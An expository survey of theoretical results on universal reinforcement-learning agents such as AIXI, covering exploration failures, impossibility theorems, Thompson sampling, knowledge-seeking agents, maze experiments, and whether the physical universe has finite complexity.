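### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. As Lattimore and Hutter report, he showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property, even if the class of environments contains only deterministic computable ones. The key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

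For example, suppose an agent can press "up", which always gives a reward of 1/2, or "down", which initially gives 0. In one of two possible environments, ten consecutive presses of "down" raise its reward to 1 for every later press, while in the other its reward stays at 0. The agent discounts rewards geometrically, weighting each one 0.99 times as much as the one before it.

Pressing "up" forever has a value of 0.5. Pressing "down" ten times has a value of 0.904 if the hidden reward exists and 0.452 if it does not, since the agent then returns to "up". The agent should therefore try "down" only if it gives the hidden reward a probability above 10.6%. If it starts at 5%, it presses "up" and receives a reward of 1/2, which is certain in both environments, so the probability stays at 5% forever. If the hidden reward does exist, the agent's value at every step is 0.404 lower than it could be,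 even though it predicts every percept correctly. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, the hidden reward would start at about 5% if the program for the environment containing it were only about four bits longer than the program for the other environment.

The class in this example contains two deterministic environments, each with positive weight. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, observe that Bayesian agents can fail even in finite classes like this one. At 5%, the experiment has a lower expected value than pressing "up", so the agent has not miscalculated.

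### What no agent can do

Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent, Bayesian or not, could do better. They proved that no policy (a fixed function from histories to actions) is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function.

The proof starts with an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With a discount of 0.99, a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop pressing "down" 29 times in a row, because each such stretch would pull its value well below 1/2. Let T be a time after which it never does so. A second environment is identical until T, but 29 consecutive presses of "down" after T unlock a reward of 1. The policy behaves as before and never finds this reward, so its value stays at 1/2 or less, while the best value is at least 3/4.

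The second environment has finite complexity even if the policy is incomputable, because the environment's program needs only the number T and a way to calculate how long the stretch must be. The policy fails because it must eventually stop exploring, and an environment can change after that.

No computable policy can achieve the weaker goal either. As with computable predictors, an environment can run the policy's program to find its next action, then give a reward of 1 only for a different action. The policy then gets no reward, while the best value is 1. Lattimore and Hutter note that such an environment is about as complex as the policy. They doubt that the world is generally adversarial in this way, though an environment that is itself a learning agent could lead to an arms race in complexity.

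For some discount functions, even incomputable policies cannot be weakly optimal. With γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), half of the total weight at step t lies beyond step 2t, so the agent looks further ahead as time passes. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives 1/4, and finding a hidden reward might require pressing "down" at every step from t to 2t. By its end, each such experiment has taken up half of the agent's steps so far and lowered its average value by at least 1/64. An agent that keeps experimenting therefore never reaches the optimum on average, and an agent that stops can miss a hidden reward and lose at least 1/8 in value.

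### An agent that keeps exploring

With geometric discounting, an agent looks equally far ahead at every age, and for this case Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent. It lists the deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were true. At step k, with probability 1/k, it also begins a burst of random actions lasting about log k steps. It explores for about a hundred of its first million steps.

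The agent changes its assumed environment only when the history contradicts it, and it never moves past the true one on the list, so it eventually settles on one. Suppose the best policy for that environment does badly in the true one a substantial part of the time. Then infinitely many bursts of random actions begin at moments when the true optimal policy would reveal the difference within some fixed number of steps, h. If there are two possible actions, each of these bursts matches that policy for h steps with probability about 2^(−h), so with probability one some burst eventually does, and the history then contradicts the assumed environment.

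"Eventually" can mean extremely late. At a discount of 0.99, a shortfall of more than 0.1 must show up within about 230 steps. Bursts reach that length only after nearly 10^100 steps, and each burst then has about a 1 in 2^230 chance of choosing the right actions. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour.

### Priors that block exploration

Changing the universal machine adds only a constant to the bound on prediction errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that AIXI has no comparable guarantee, because a bad choice of machine can determine its behaviour forever.

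The proof begins with any computable policy π, however foolish, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. It adds an environment ν that produces the same percepts as ξ while the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The agent's history has the same probability under ν and ξ as long as the agent follows π, so no evidence can shift weight between ν and ξ. With ε = 0.01, ν keeps about 99% of the weight. Any deviation then has an expected value below 0.01, so AIXI follows π as long as the expected value of doing so is above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior.

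A machine for this prior needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs written for the original machine. A predictor that switched to it would make at most about 7 more errors. AIXI might never recover. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI scores 1/3 indefinitely, which is worse than guessing at random. (If it cared only about the next reward, the threat would have no force and it would predict well.)

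An agent with a fixed lifetime can end up with no preferences. Suppose it lives for 1,000 steps, with two actions available at each, and the machine's programs all begin with 1,000 arbitrary bits, one for each step. At each step whose bit is 1, the machine swaps the two actions before passing the agent's choice to the rest of the program. Averaged over all possible values of these bits, the percepts do not depend on the agent's actions, so every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss than the one behind the dogmatic prior, because all its programs are longer than 1,000 bits. The limit on prediction errors would be just as useless on such a machine.

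One could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine simulate each other with short interpreters. But if π is a policy as simple as always doing nothing, the dogmatic machine may well meet this requirement, and one still has to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of universal machine.

They also find that Pareto optimality, an older guarantee for AIXI, is empty in this setting because every policy satisfies it, including one that does nothing. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any two policies that differ, some computable environment gives reward 1 forever after the first policy's choice at the point where they differ and 0 forever after the second's. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it doesn't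 do at least as well as the first in every environment.

### Removing hypotheses with certainty and with risk

The "up" and "down" example suggests a different rule, which is to try whatever could turn out best. Sunehag and Hutter study an agent that follows this rule for a finite class of environments. Among the deterministic environments that fit its history, the agent picks the one that allows the highest value. It follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts its choice. In the example, it would press "down" ten times whatever the odds, and would then either have the reward or know that there isn't one.

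The method works because, if nothing ever contradicts an optimistic hypothesis, the agent receives the reward it predicts, which is at least as much as the agent could get in the true environment. If something does contradict the hypothesis, the agent removes it permanently. The true environment is never removed, so a class of N environments allows fewer than N removals. Sunehag and Hutter use this to bound the number of steps at which the agent's value falls short of the optimum by more than a chosen amount. For 100 environments, a discount factor of 0.99 and a shortfall of 10% of the maximum value, the bound is about 23,000 steps.

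This limit is proportional to N, whereas a predictor that averages over 100 equally weighted deterministic environments makes at most 6 errors. The difference is partly due to acting itself, because an agent may learn only whether its guess was right. For example, an agent trying to open a lock with 100 possible combinations may fail 99 times. For the class of all deterministic computable environments, N is infinite, so this limit no longer applies.

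In a stochastic class, observations may never rule out a hypothesis about the environment. A coin that lands heads 40% of the time can produce any finite sequence of flips, so a run of heads makes that hypothesis less likely but never impossible. Sunehag and Hutter therefore remove an environment when the probability it assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability assigned by any environment in the class. Lowering z removes true hypotheses less often but keeps false ones for longer.

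Suppose one lever pays a coin half the time, and a second pays with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. The agent removes a hypothesis once the odds against it reach 100 to 1. Each payment from the second lever multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If the true probability is 0.4, the log odds of 0.6 fall by an average of 0.2 · ln 1.5, or 0.081, per pull, which gives an estimate of ln 100 / 0.081, or about 57 pulls. The actual average is 60, because the odds change in steps and pass 100 to 1 only when failures outnumber payments by 12.

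| | Lever that always or never pays | Lever that pays with probability 0.6 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pulls to reject the good hypothesis when it is false | 1 | 60 |
| Average cost of those pulls, compared with the safe lever | 0.5 coins | 6 coins |
| Chance of rejecting the good hypothesis when it is true | 0 | about 1 in 130 |

The 1 in 130 chance is (2/3)^12, the probability that failures ever outnumber successes by 12 on a lever that pays 60% of the time. If that happens, the agent goes back to the safe lever and loses 0.1 coins per pull from then on. It gathers no further evidence about the better lever, so it never discovers the mistake. Testing until the odds reach 10,000 to 1 would reduce the risk to about 1 in 11,000, but would take 115 pulls on average. Closer probabilities take much longer to tell apart. Distinguishing 0.51 from 0.49 at odds of 100 to 1 takes about 5,800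 pulls.

The general theorem has the same trade-off. With N stochastic environments, the agent's value eventually stays within any chosen distance of the optimum with probability at least 1 − z(N − 1). For z = 0.01, this lower bound is 99% with two environments but 1% with 100, where a 99% bound requires z to be about 0.0001. For an infinite class, no positive z gives a guarantee.

Some false hypotheses survive any threshold. Sunehag and Hutter apply the merging theorem that Hutter used for MDL, which shows that, with probability one, the forecasts of the agent's own future under these hypotheses approach the true ones. An optimistic agent therefore again receives nearly the reward that these hypotheses predict. For stochastic classes, the result guarantees only that the number of bad steps is finite, and gives no bound on it.

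### Thompson sampling and recoverable mistakes

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) drops the requirement of a finite class. Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and was originally a method for choosing among uncertain options, such as the levers of a slot machine. The version for general environments draws one environment at random according to the current posterior weights, follows the best policy for that environment for roughly as long as future rewards matter under the discounting, and then draws again.

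An environment with a posterior weight of 5% therefore determines the agent's behaviour about 5% of the time. In the example with the hidden reward, the agent would eventually draw the environment that contains the reward and press "down" ten times. More generally, the weight of the true environment does not fall to zero, so the agent keeps trying the policy that is best for that environment and learns how much reward it yields. For any countable class of stochastic environments that contains the true one, the agent's expected shortfall in value tends to zero. Leike and colleagues call this asymptotic optimality in mean. An agent with this property can still make serious mistakes at any time, provided that their probability tends to zero.

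This falls short of strong optimality. In the counterexample, action β gives a reward of 1/2. Action α gives 0, but two αs in a row lead to a better reward if a hidden path has opened. There is one environment for each time the path might open, and in the true environment it never opens. No history can rule out the environments in which the path opens later, so the agent always has some chance of drawing one of them. It then takes the first α and is committed to the second, although turning back would be better. With a discount of 1/2, this leaves it at least 0.125 below the optimum. With probability one, the agent makes this mistake infinitely often, though more and more rarely.

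The guarantee does not protect an agent from irreversible moves either. To address this, Leike and colleagues consider regret, the expected reward an agent loses over its first m steps compared with the best policy for those steps. In the environment with left and right, regret is m after the wrong first move. They show that regret grows more slowly than m if the environment is recoverable and the discount function meets some mild conditions. An environment is recoverable if the share of the remaining value lost by following the worst policy until step t, and the optimal one afterwards, tends to zero as t grows. In the environment with left and right, this share is always 100%.

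Whether a mistake is recoverable also depends on the discounting. Suppose the worst possible detour takes ten unrewarded steps to undo. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, the agent always loses 9.6% of the value during these steps, so the environment is not recoverable, even though the agent can get back. Leike and colleagues suggest the discount function γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the agent look further ahead over time. The agent then loses about 5% of the value if it takes the same detour at step 10,000, and about 0.5% at step 1,000,000.

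Without recoverability, regret can grow in proportion to m even for an agent that knows the environment and acts optimally for its discount function, as Leike also notes. Suppose an agent with a discount of 1/2 can choose either a single reward of 1 followed by nothing, or a reward of 0.4 at every step. The single reward has a discounted value of 0.5 and the repeated reward has a value of 0.4, so the agent takes the single reward. After a million steps it has given up almost 400,000 units of reward. This regret comes from the agent's heavy discounting, so learning more about the environment would not reduce it.

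Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Leike and colleagues describe a machine with one lever that gives a reward of 1 − ε and n other levers, one of which gives 1 while the rest give nothing. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a Bayesian agent that plans for 1,000 steps pulls the first lever every time and gets 10 units less than it would by always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other levers first and loses about 500 units. It is guaranteed to find the best lever, but the Bayesian agent collects more reward over the 1,000 steps.

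### How a randomised agent escapes the impossibility result

In 2015 *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing the 2011 theorem. A year later Leike and colleagues described it as impossible for deterministic policies and an open question for random ones. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), Cohen, Catt and Hutter constructed a random policy that achieves strong asymptotic optimality with probability one in all computable stochastic environments, as long as the agent does not become ever more far-sighted.

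The agent, Inq, usually takes the action that is best under its current beliefs. Sometimes it instead takes a step of an "expedition", a plan of m steps expected to yield information about which environment is the true one. At each step, the probability of following a given expedition is proportional to the information expected from it, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m+1)). Inq decides again after every step whether to continue. For a ten-step expedition the limit is 1/1,100, so the probability of choosing all ten steps is at most about 4 × 10^(−31).

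These tiny probabilities are still enough, because the agent's prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty. If some expedition went on promising information, the agent would go on following it with a probability that did not vanish. It would then complete the expedition infinitely often and gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible. The expected information from every expedition therefore tends to zero, and so does the agent's probability of exploring. By then, its forecasts over any fixed number of steps are accurate for whatever it might do. (The usual weights 2^(−K) can have infinite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues use a prior that falls slightly faster with complexity.)

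The 2011 proof fails for such an agent because it needs a time T after which exploration is over. A random policy can explore with probability 1/t at step t. It then explores about 14 times in the first million steps, about 28 times in the first trillion, and infinitely often in total, so there is no such T. A small probability of exploring lowers the policy's value only slightly, because that value is an average over the policy's own future choices. A deterministic policy either includes a long experiment at a given point or does not, and each experiment it includes is certain to lower its value.

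Randomness alone is not enough. Thompson sampling is also random, but after drawing an environment it commits to that environment's policy, and its value drops while it follows that policy, whereas Inq can stop exploring after any step.

| Result | Environments | Policies | Discounting | Form of optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 impossibility theorem | Deterministic computable | Deterministic | Any computable function | Strong: impossible |
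| 2011 far-sighted case | Deterministic computable | Deterministic | 1/(k(k+1)) | Weak: impossible |
| 2011 agent with random bursts | Deterministic computable | Random | Geometric | Weak: achieved |
| Thompson sampling | Any countable stochastic class | Random | Any with a finite sum | In mean: achieved |
| Inq | Stochastic computable | Random | Fixed limit on how far ahead the agent looks | Strong: achieved |

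The positive results in the last two rows also cover deterministic environments, since these are a special case of stochastic ones. Whether an agent can be strongly optimal here depends on its own randomness and how far ahead it looks, not on whether the environment is random. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unlimited horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, because the future it has to account for may grow faster than its knowledge, but they left the question open.

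Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. Cohen and colleagues state that a simple modification of the 2011 argument rules out strong optimality for computable random policies. For example, an environment can estimate the policy's action probabilities and reward an action that the policy is unlikely to take.

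For smaller classes, Inq can be computable, and Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of it in simulated grids where one square gave a reward 75% of the time. On a 10 by 10 grid, it performed about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent that explores in dedicated phases. On a 20 by 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because Thompson sampling often drew environments in which the rewarding square was too far away for its six-step planning to reach, and then moved at random.

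Simpler methods, such as occasionally trying a random action, are optimal only in much narrower classes, according to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). They work when the agent keeps returning to the same situations. In Cohen and colleagues' example, a program that holds conversations never returns to the same state.

### Whether an agent should explore everything

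All these forms of optimality require an agent to take risks that most people would refuse. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and has a button that nobody has pressed. In one environment the button raises the reward to 1 forever, and in another it reduces the reward to 0 forever. The agent cannot find out which environment it is in without pressing the button. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments has to press it eventually, and in the second environment it then loses all future reward. Leike and colleagues say that such an agent must explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

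A Bayesian agent presses the button only if it thinks the good outcome is more likely than the bad one. If it puts the chance of the good outcome at 10%, it leaves the button alone and keeps its reward of 1/2. This caution also prevents it from being asymptotically optimal, since it may be turning down a permanent reward of 1. Declining is sensible if the 10% reflects real knowledge, but the agent has no good reason to decline if the figure merely reflects the choice of universal machine, as with the dogmatic prior.

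Assuming recoverability would exclude the environment in which the button is a trap, but assuming finite complexity does not, because a program for a trap can be very short.

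## Seeking information when the environment is noisy

AIXI stops exploring when it expects an experiment to lose more reward than it gains. An agent whose only goal is to learn which environment it is in has no such reason to stop. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced such an agent and placed it halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Like AIXI, it chooses actions, but it doesn't need a teacher to give it rewards. This first design works when every possible environment is deterministic, but a source of noise can stop it from learning anything.

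The agent plans exactly as AIXI does, but it puts a utility u, which it calculates from its own beliefs, in place of the reward. Orseau proposed two versions:

u_Square = −ξ(e | h)

u_Shannon = −log₂ ξ(e | h)

Here e is the new percept and h is the history, including the action the agent has just taken. Both utilities are higher for percepts that the mixture ξ assigned a lower probability. The second, known as surprise, is measured in bits. A percept with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits.

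### Surprise in a deterministic world

A deterministic hypothesis gives each percept a probability of 0 or 1, so ξ(e | h) is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to hypotheses predicting e. When e arrives, all the other hypotheses are ruled out. A percept with probability 1/8 therefore eliminates seven eighths of the weight, and its surprise is 3 bits, one for each time the weight has halved.

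Suppose eight deterministic hypotheses are equally likely, and the agent can choose between two experiments. The first separates them into two groups of four, so its result always has a surprise of 1 bit. The second tests one hypothesis against the other seven. Its result has a surprise of 3 bits if that hypothesis is true but only 0.19 bits otherwise, an average of 0.54 bits. The Shannon agent and the Square agent both choose the first experiment. The Square agent's expected utility is −0.5 for the first experiment and −0.78 for the second.

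When the surviving hypotheses predict the same results for every action, no action can give the agent information about which one is true. Until then, even an unlikely hypothesis is worth testing if no other action offers more information. Orseau proved that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, which determine how far ahead it looks. This does not conflict with Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem, because that theorem concerns rewards that the environment sets, while Orseau's agent is optimal only with respect to its own utility.

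Hypotheses that may stop producing output need care even without noise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* describes two such environments that the agent can tell apart only by taking one particular action. If the agent doesn't rescale its probabilities to add up to one, it may not try to find out which environment it is in.

### Why noise traps the agent

Every flip of a fair coin gives the agent 1 bit of surprise, however many flips it has already seen. Suppose the agent can flip such a coin or search 100 boxes, one of which contains a lamp. Opening the first box has an expected surprise of only 0.08 bits, because the box is probably empty. Searching all the boxes would yield at most 6.6 bits, while flipping the coin forever yields 100 bits at a discount factor of 0.99. The agent therefore flips the coin, and because it then faces the same choice again,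 it never opens a box.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that his first agent might stare at a detuned television forever. He thought one could call this a form of self-delusion, since the agent mistakes noise for information.

### Rewarding a change in beliefs

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. This is the divergence between the agent's beliefs after the percept and its beliefs before it:

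IG(e) = Σ w(ν | h, e) · log₂ [w(ν | h, e) / w(ν | h)], summed over all hypotheses ν

Here w(ν | h) is the weight of ν before the percept and w(ν | h, e) is its weight afterwards. If the percept changes no weights, every ratio is 1 and the gain is zero.

By Bayes' rule, each ratio equals ν(e | h)/ξ(e | h). Averaging over the percepts that ξ expects then gives

expected information gain = Σ w(ν | h) · Σ ν(e | h) · log₂ [ν(e | h)/ξ(e | h)]

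The inner sum runs over percepts and is the relative entropy between the forecasts of ν and those of ξ, which also appears in the convergence proof for random sources. Splitting the logarithm turns the right-hand side into the expected surprise under ξ minus the surprise that would remain, on average, for someone who knew which hypothesis was true. This second term is the noise. It is zero if every hypothesis is deterministic, so in that case seeking surprise is the same as seeking information.

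| What the agent watches | Expected surprise (bits) | Noise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin known to be fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A coin with either two heads or two tails, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A lever that pays with probability 0.6 or 0.4, equally likely | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |

The Shannon agent is indifferent between these three, and so is the Square agent, which expects −0.5 from each. The information-seeking agent flips the second coin once and then knows the answer. It has reason to watch the lever for longer, since each pull reveals only a little, but it never has reason to flip the fair coin. With the 100 boxes, this agent would start searching because the expected gain of 0.08 bits is positive.

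Aslanides and other later authors define the gain slightly differently, as the fall in the entropy, or uncertainty, of the agent's beliefs. A single percept can increase this entropy. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a lever gives a reward with probability 0.1, and 10% sure that it does so with probability 0.9. If the lever gives a reward, the agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely. Its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so the gain is −0.53, while the divergence is 0.74. But averaged over both outcomes, each definition gives 0.21 bits, so an agent that plans by expected gain acts the same way under either.

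Information gain depends on what counts as a hypothesis. AIXI acts the same whether its prior represents a fair coin as one stochastic environment or as a collection of deterministic programs. But a knowledge-seeking agent that uses the collection would again value noise, because every flip eliminates half of the programs and so yields a full bit of information about which one is running. Using information gain solves this problem only if the agent's hypotheses are probability distributions that don't specify the random bits.

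A coin of unknown bias falls between these cases, because the total information gained from watching it grows only logarithmically, like the redundancy of a mixture over all biases. The nth flip yields about 0.72/n bits, which is less than a thousandth of a bit after a thousand flips. The agent will then prefer to investigate almost anything else it doesn't know.

### What the agent is certain to learn

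Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, whereas AIXI's predictions are generally accurate only for the actions it takes. Their result holds for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior over that class, provided the true environment is in it. They focus on the class of all computable stochastic environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's.

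The reason is easiest to see when the prior has finite entropy, because the total expected information gain then cannot exceed that entropy. With 100 equally likely hypotheses, the limit is about 6.64 bits. Let V be the discounted gain that the agent expects from its best plan at a given step. With a discount of 0.99, each bit gained adds at most 1 bit to V at the step where it arrives, 0.99 bits at the step before, and so on, for a total of at most 100 bits. On average, the sum of V over all steps is therefore at most about 664 bits, and V exceeds 0.1 bits at no more than about 6,640 steps.

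V is the value of the best plan, so no other plan offers more. When V is close to zero, the agent would learn little from any plan within the period that its discounting covers, so it must already predict the results of every plan well.

The agent need not become certain of one hypothesis. John Aslanides's master's thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), uses the example that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. There is always another such hypothesis with a later date, and the agent can rule out each one only after its date passes. The theorem requires only that these hypotheses make little difference to the agent's forecasts.

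Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent that enters a trap where nothing new can happen gives up everything it could still learn elsewhere. This caution is narrower than most people would want. If the untested button has a 10% chance of leading to permanent reward and otherwise leads to a trap, a reward-seeking agent leaves it alone. An information-seeking agent with nothing else to learn presses it, because doing so would yield 0.47 bits.

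### Tests in small mazes

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares these agents in simulated mazes, using AIXIjs, software that also runs as demonstrations in a web browser. The standard maze is a 10-by-10 grid of tiles, some of which are walls. At each step, the agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stays put, then sees which of the four adjacent tiles are walls. One tile contains a dispenser that gives the agent 100 points with probability 0.75 whenever it is there. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent can find it only by receiving points.

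Every agent planned six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures for each decision. Aslanides and colleagues gave the agents two kinds of beliefs. In the first, the agent knew the maze and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, which gave 100 hypotheses. In the second, it started without a map and had separate beliefs about each tile. The thesis reports the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, with one standard deviation.

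| Utility | Agent knows the maze | Agent starts without a map |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The information-seeking agent explores most in both columns, but the first column is weak evidence for its method. Once an agent finds the dispenser, it has nothing left to learn. The Square and Shannon agents then stay on the dispenser, the only source of noise in the maze. The information-seeking agent is then indifferent between all actions and moves at random, which, according to the thesis, explains at least part of its lead.

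The second column is more informative, because an agent that finds the dispenser learns little about the tiles it has not visited. The information-seeking agent had covered over 90% of the maze after only 100 steps. It used an approximate measure of information gain, because calculating the exact entropy of its beliefs about all the tiles required too much computation. The Shannon agent's low score may be partly due to the planner, which must be given the largest possible utility in advance. Surprise has no upper limit, so the programmer has to guess a value.

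In a separate demonstration, Aslanides placed a tile that produces uniformly random percepts next to the agent's starting position. The Square and Shannon agents watched it and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignored it. He designed the tile to be more surprising than anything else in the maze, so the demonstration illustrates the theory but doesn't show how often ordinary noise would trap an agent.

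When the agents knew the maze, both surprise-seeking agents collected more reward than an approximation of AIXI that was seeking reward. Surprise-seeking happened to help because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward, but an agent that maximises expected reward should still have done at least as well. Giving the AIXI approximation 2,000 simulated futures per decision made little difference. Aslanides thought neither a software bug nor a weakness in the planner was a plausible cause, and left the result unexplained.

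The approximation of AIXI also did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it gave one 75% of the time. A deterministic dispenser lets the agent rule out a location after one visit. Aslanides and colleagues think the few remaining hypotheses made planning difficult for an agent that looked only a few steps ahead. Faster learning therefore led to worse behaviour, the opposite of what the theory predicts for an agent with unlimited computing power.

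An agent that acts on the simplest hypothesis not yet contradicted did better than the AIXI approximation in the deterministic maze. Its list of hypotheses happened to begin with locations near the starting point. The strict form of this agent relies on percepts to eliminate hypotheses, so it fails under noise for much the same reason as the first knowledge-seeking agents. Aslanides and colleagues describe a version that also penalises hypotheses that give the history a low probability.

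### Information that is not worth having

An agent that seeks information gain has no incentive to observe pure noise, but it may still learn facts that are irrelevant to its rewards. Suppose a wall in the maze displays a million fixed random digits that have no effect on anything else. Reading them tells the agent which environment it is in, so it would read them all if nothing more informative were available. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a different measure of exploration that takes rewards into account. The paper uses it to compare how several algorithms divide their time between exploring and collecting reward on slot machines with several levers.

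BayesExp normally maximises expected reward and seeks information only when the amount it could gain exceeds a threshold. It then explores for about as long as its discounting gives future rewards significant weight, before returning to collecting reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that both curiosity and reward maximisation lead universal agents to seek states that keep many options open, which it describes as power-seeking. The argument concerns Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that matches its long-run performance under suitable conditions. An information-seeking agent that avoids traps is a simple example, because a state with more options usually leaves more to find out.

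## Is the physical world's complexity finite?

The guarantees for predicting, collecting reward and seeking information all assume that the true environment is in the class the agent considers. For an agent in the physical world, this means some finite program prints the agent's percepts or computes their probabilities. Physicists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program exists, partly because they are discussing different claims.

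### When the claim is trivial

Any finite history has finite complexity, because a program can simply contain a record of it. The claim that the world has finite complexity therefore needs a stricter reading. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) gives one for finite histories and another for infinite ones. A finite history is compressible if the shortest program that prints it and halts has fewer symbols than the history. An infinite history is compressible if any finite program computes it. Almost no histories meet either condition, by the counting argument used earlier for coin flips, so the claim that ours does is substantial.

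The claim can also become trivial in the opposite way, if the program prints too much. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) considers the sequence 110111001011…, which is the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on written one after another. A very short program prints this sequence, which contains every finite string, including a high-resolution film of our universe up to now. But using it to predict anything requires knowing where the film begins, and that position takes about as many bits to write down as the film. Hutter regards such a model as a theory of nothing. A useful program has to produce the agent's own percepts, and any bits needed to find them in its output count towards its length.

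### Laws that a computer can simulate

The physical Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine could simulate the universe in perfect detail. According to the forum post *An additional problem with Solomonoff induction*, an infinite universe satisfies the thesis as long as a machine can simulate each finite portion. This condition is meaningful only if one program works for all the portions, because every finite portion of any history has some program that simulates it.

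The main evidence for the thesis is that computers can simulate all the known laws of physics, including quantum mechanics, to any desired precision. According to the post, this evidence is not very strong, since physicists still lack a unified theory and the current laws fail near singularities. The post's argument for preferring the thesis is that it is the simplest hypothesis that fits the known laws. This argument cannot independently support the universal prior, which already assumes that simpler hypotheses are more likely.

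The known laws also appear to be short. Hutter guesses that the standard model of particle physics and gravity would together fill about three pages, including definitions of the symbols and the underlying mathematics. A program to simulate them might take ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and he conjectures that the shortest one could be a tenth as long. If K(μ) were 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, the limit on the mixture's total squared error would be about 111,000. If it were 16,000 bits, the limit would be about 11,000. A camera that sends a million bits per second produces more symbols than either limit in a fraction of a second. These figures leave out the initial state of the universe and the camera's location, and Hutter warns that the axioms behind them are probably inconsistent.

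Schmidhuber makes the stronger assumption that the universe evolves in discrete time steps and that a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. A program then needs only the first state and a rule for computing each state from the previous one. He assumes from the start that some program computes our universe, and argues only that this program is probably short, because our history is much more regular than it could have been and the universal prior gives most of the weight for a regular history to short programs. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) treats the existence of a short program as an open question. Its author, like Konrad Zuse, Stephen Wolfram and Edward Fredkin, expects one to exist, and lists Seth Lloyd and David Deutsch among those with contrary views.

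A string of bits can exactly describe a universe with continuous space, which has uncountably many points. Hutter gives the example of tiny balls moving through ordinary space and time. One can encode this universe by listing all the points with rational coordinates and writing a 1 for each point that a ball occupies and a 0 for each empty one. The string is infinite, however, and the method does not show that any program prints it.

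### How much information a region can hold

Storing a bit takes energy, and too much energy in a small volume creates a black hole. Physicists therefore think that a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information. The Bekenstein bound, together with a conjecture called the holographic principle, limits the number of bits to roughly the region's surface area divided by the square of the Planck length (about 1.6 × 10^(−35) metres). For a cubic centimetre, the limit is on the order of 10^66 bits.

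In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies such limits to everything within our cosmic horizon. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. From the density of matter and an age of about 10^10 years, Lloyd calculates that the universe can have performed about 10^120 operations. He calculates the number of bits from the entropy matter would have if it all turned into radiation, which gives about 10^90. Including gravity raises this to about 10^120, though he cautions that an accurate figure must wait for a quantum theory of gravity. Lloyd reads these numbers as upper limits on what all the matter in the universe could have computed, and as lower limits on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly. He considers it more controversial to say that the universe itself is performing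 this computation.

A limit on information does imply finite complexity for a closed system that follows a fixed rule. If the system has N bits, it has at most 2^N distinguishable states, so a finite table can list which state follows each one, and the system starts to repeat itself after at most 2^N steps. But for 10^90 bits the table would have 2^(10^90) rows. Prediction bounds based on a table that large would be useless, so useful bounds also require laws that can be stated briefly.

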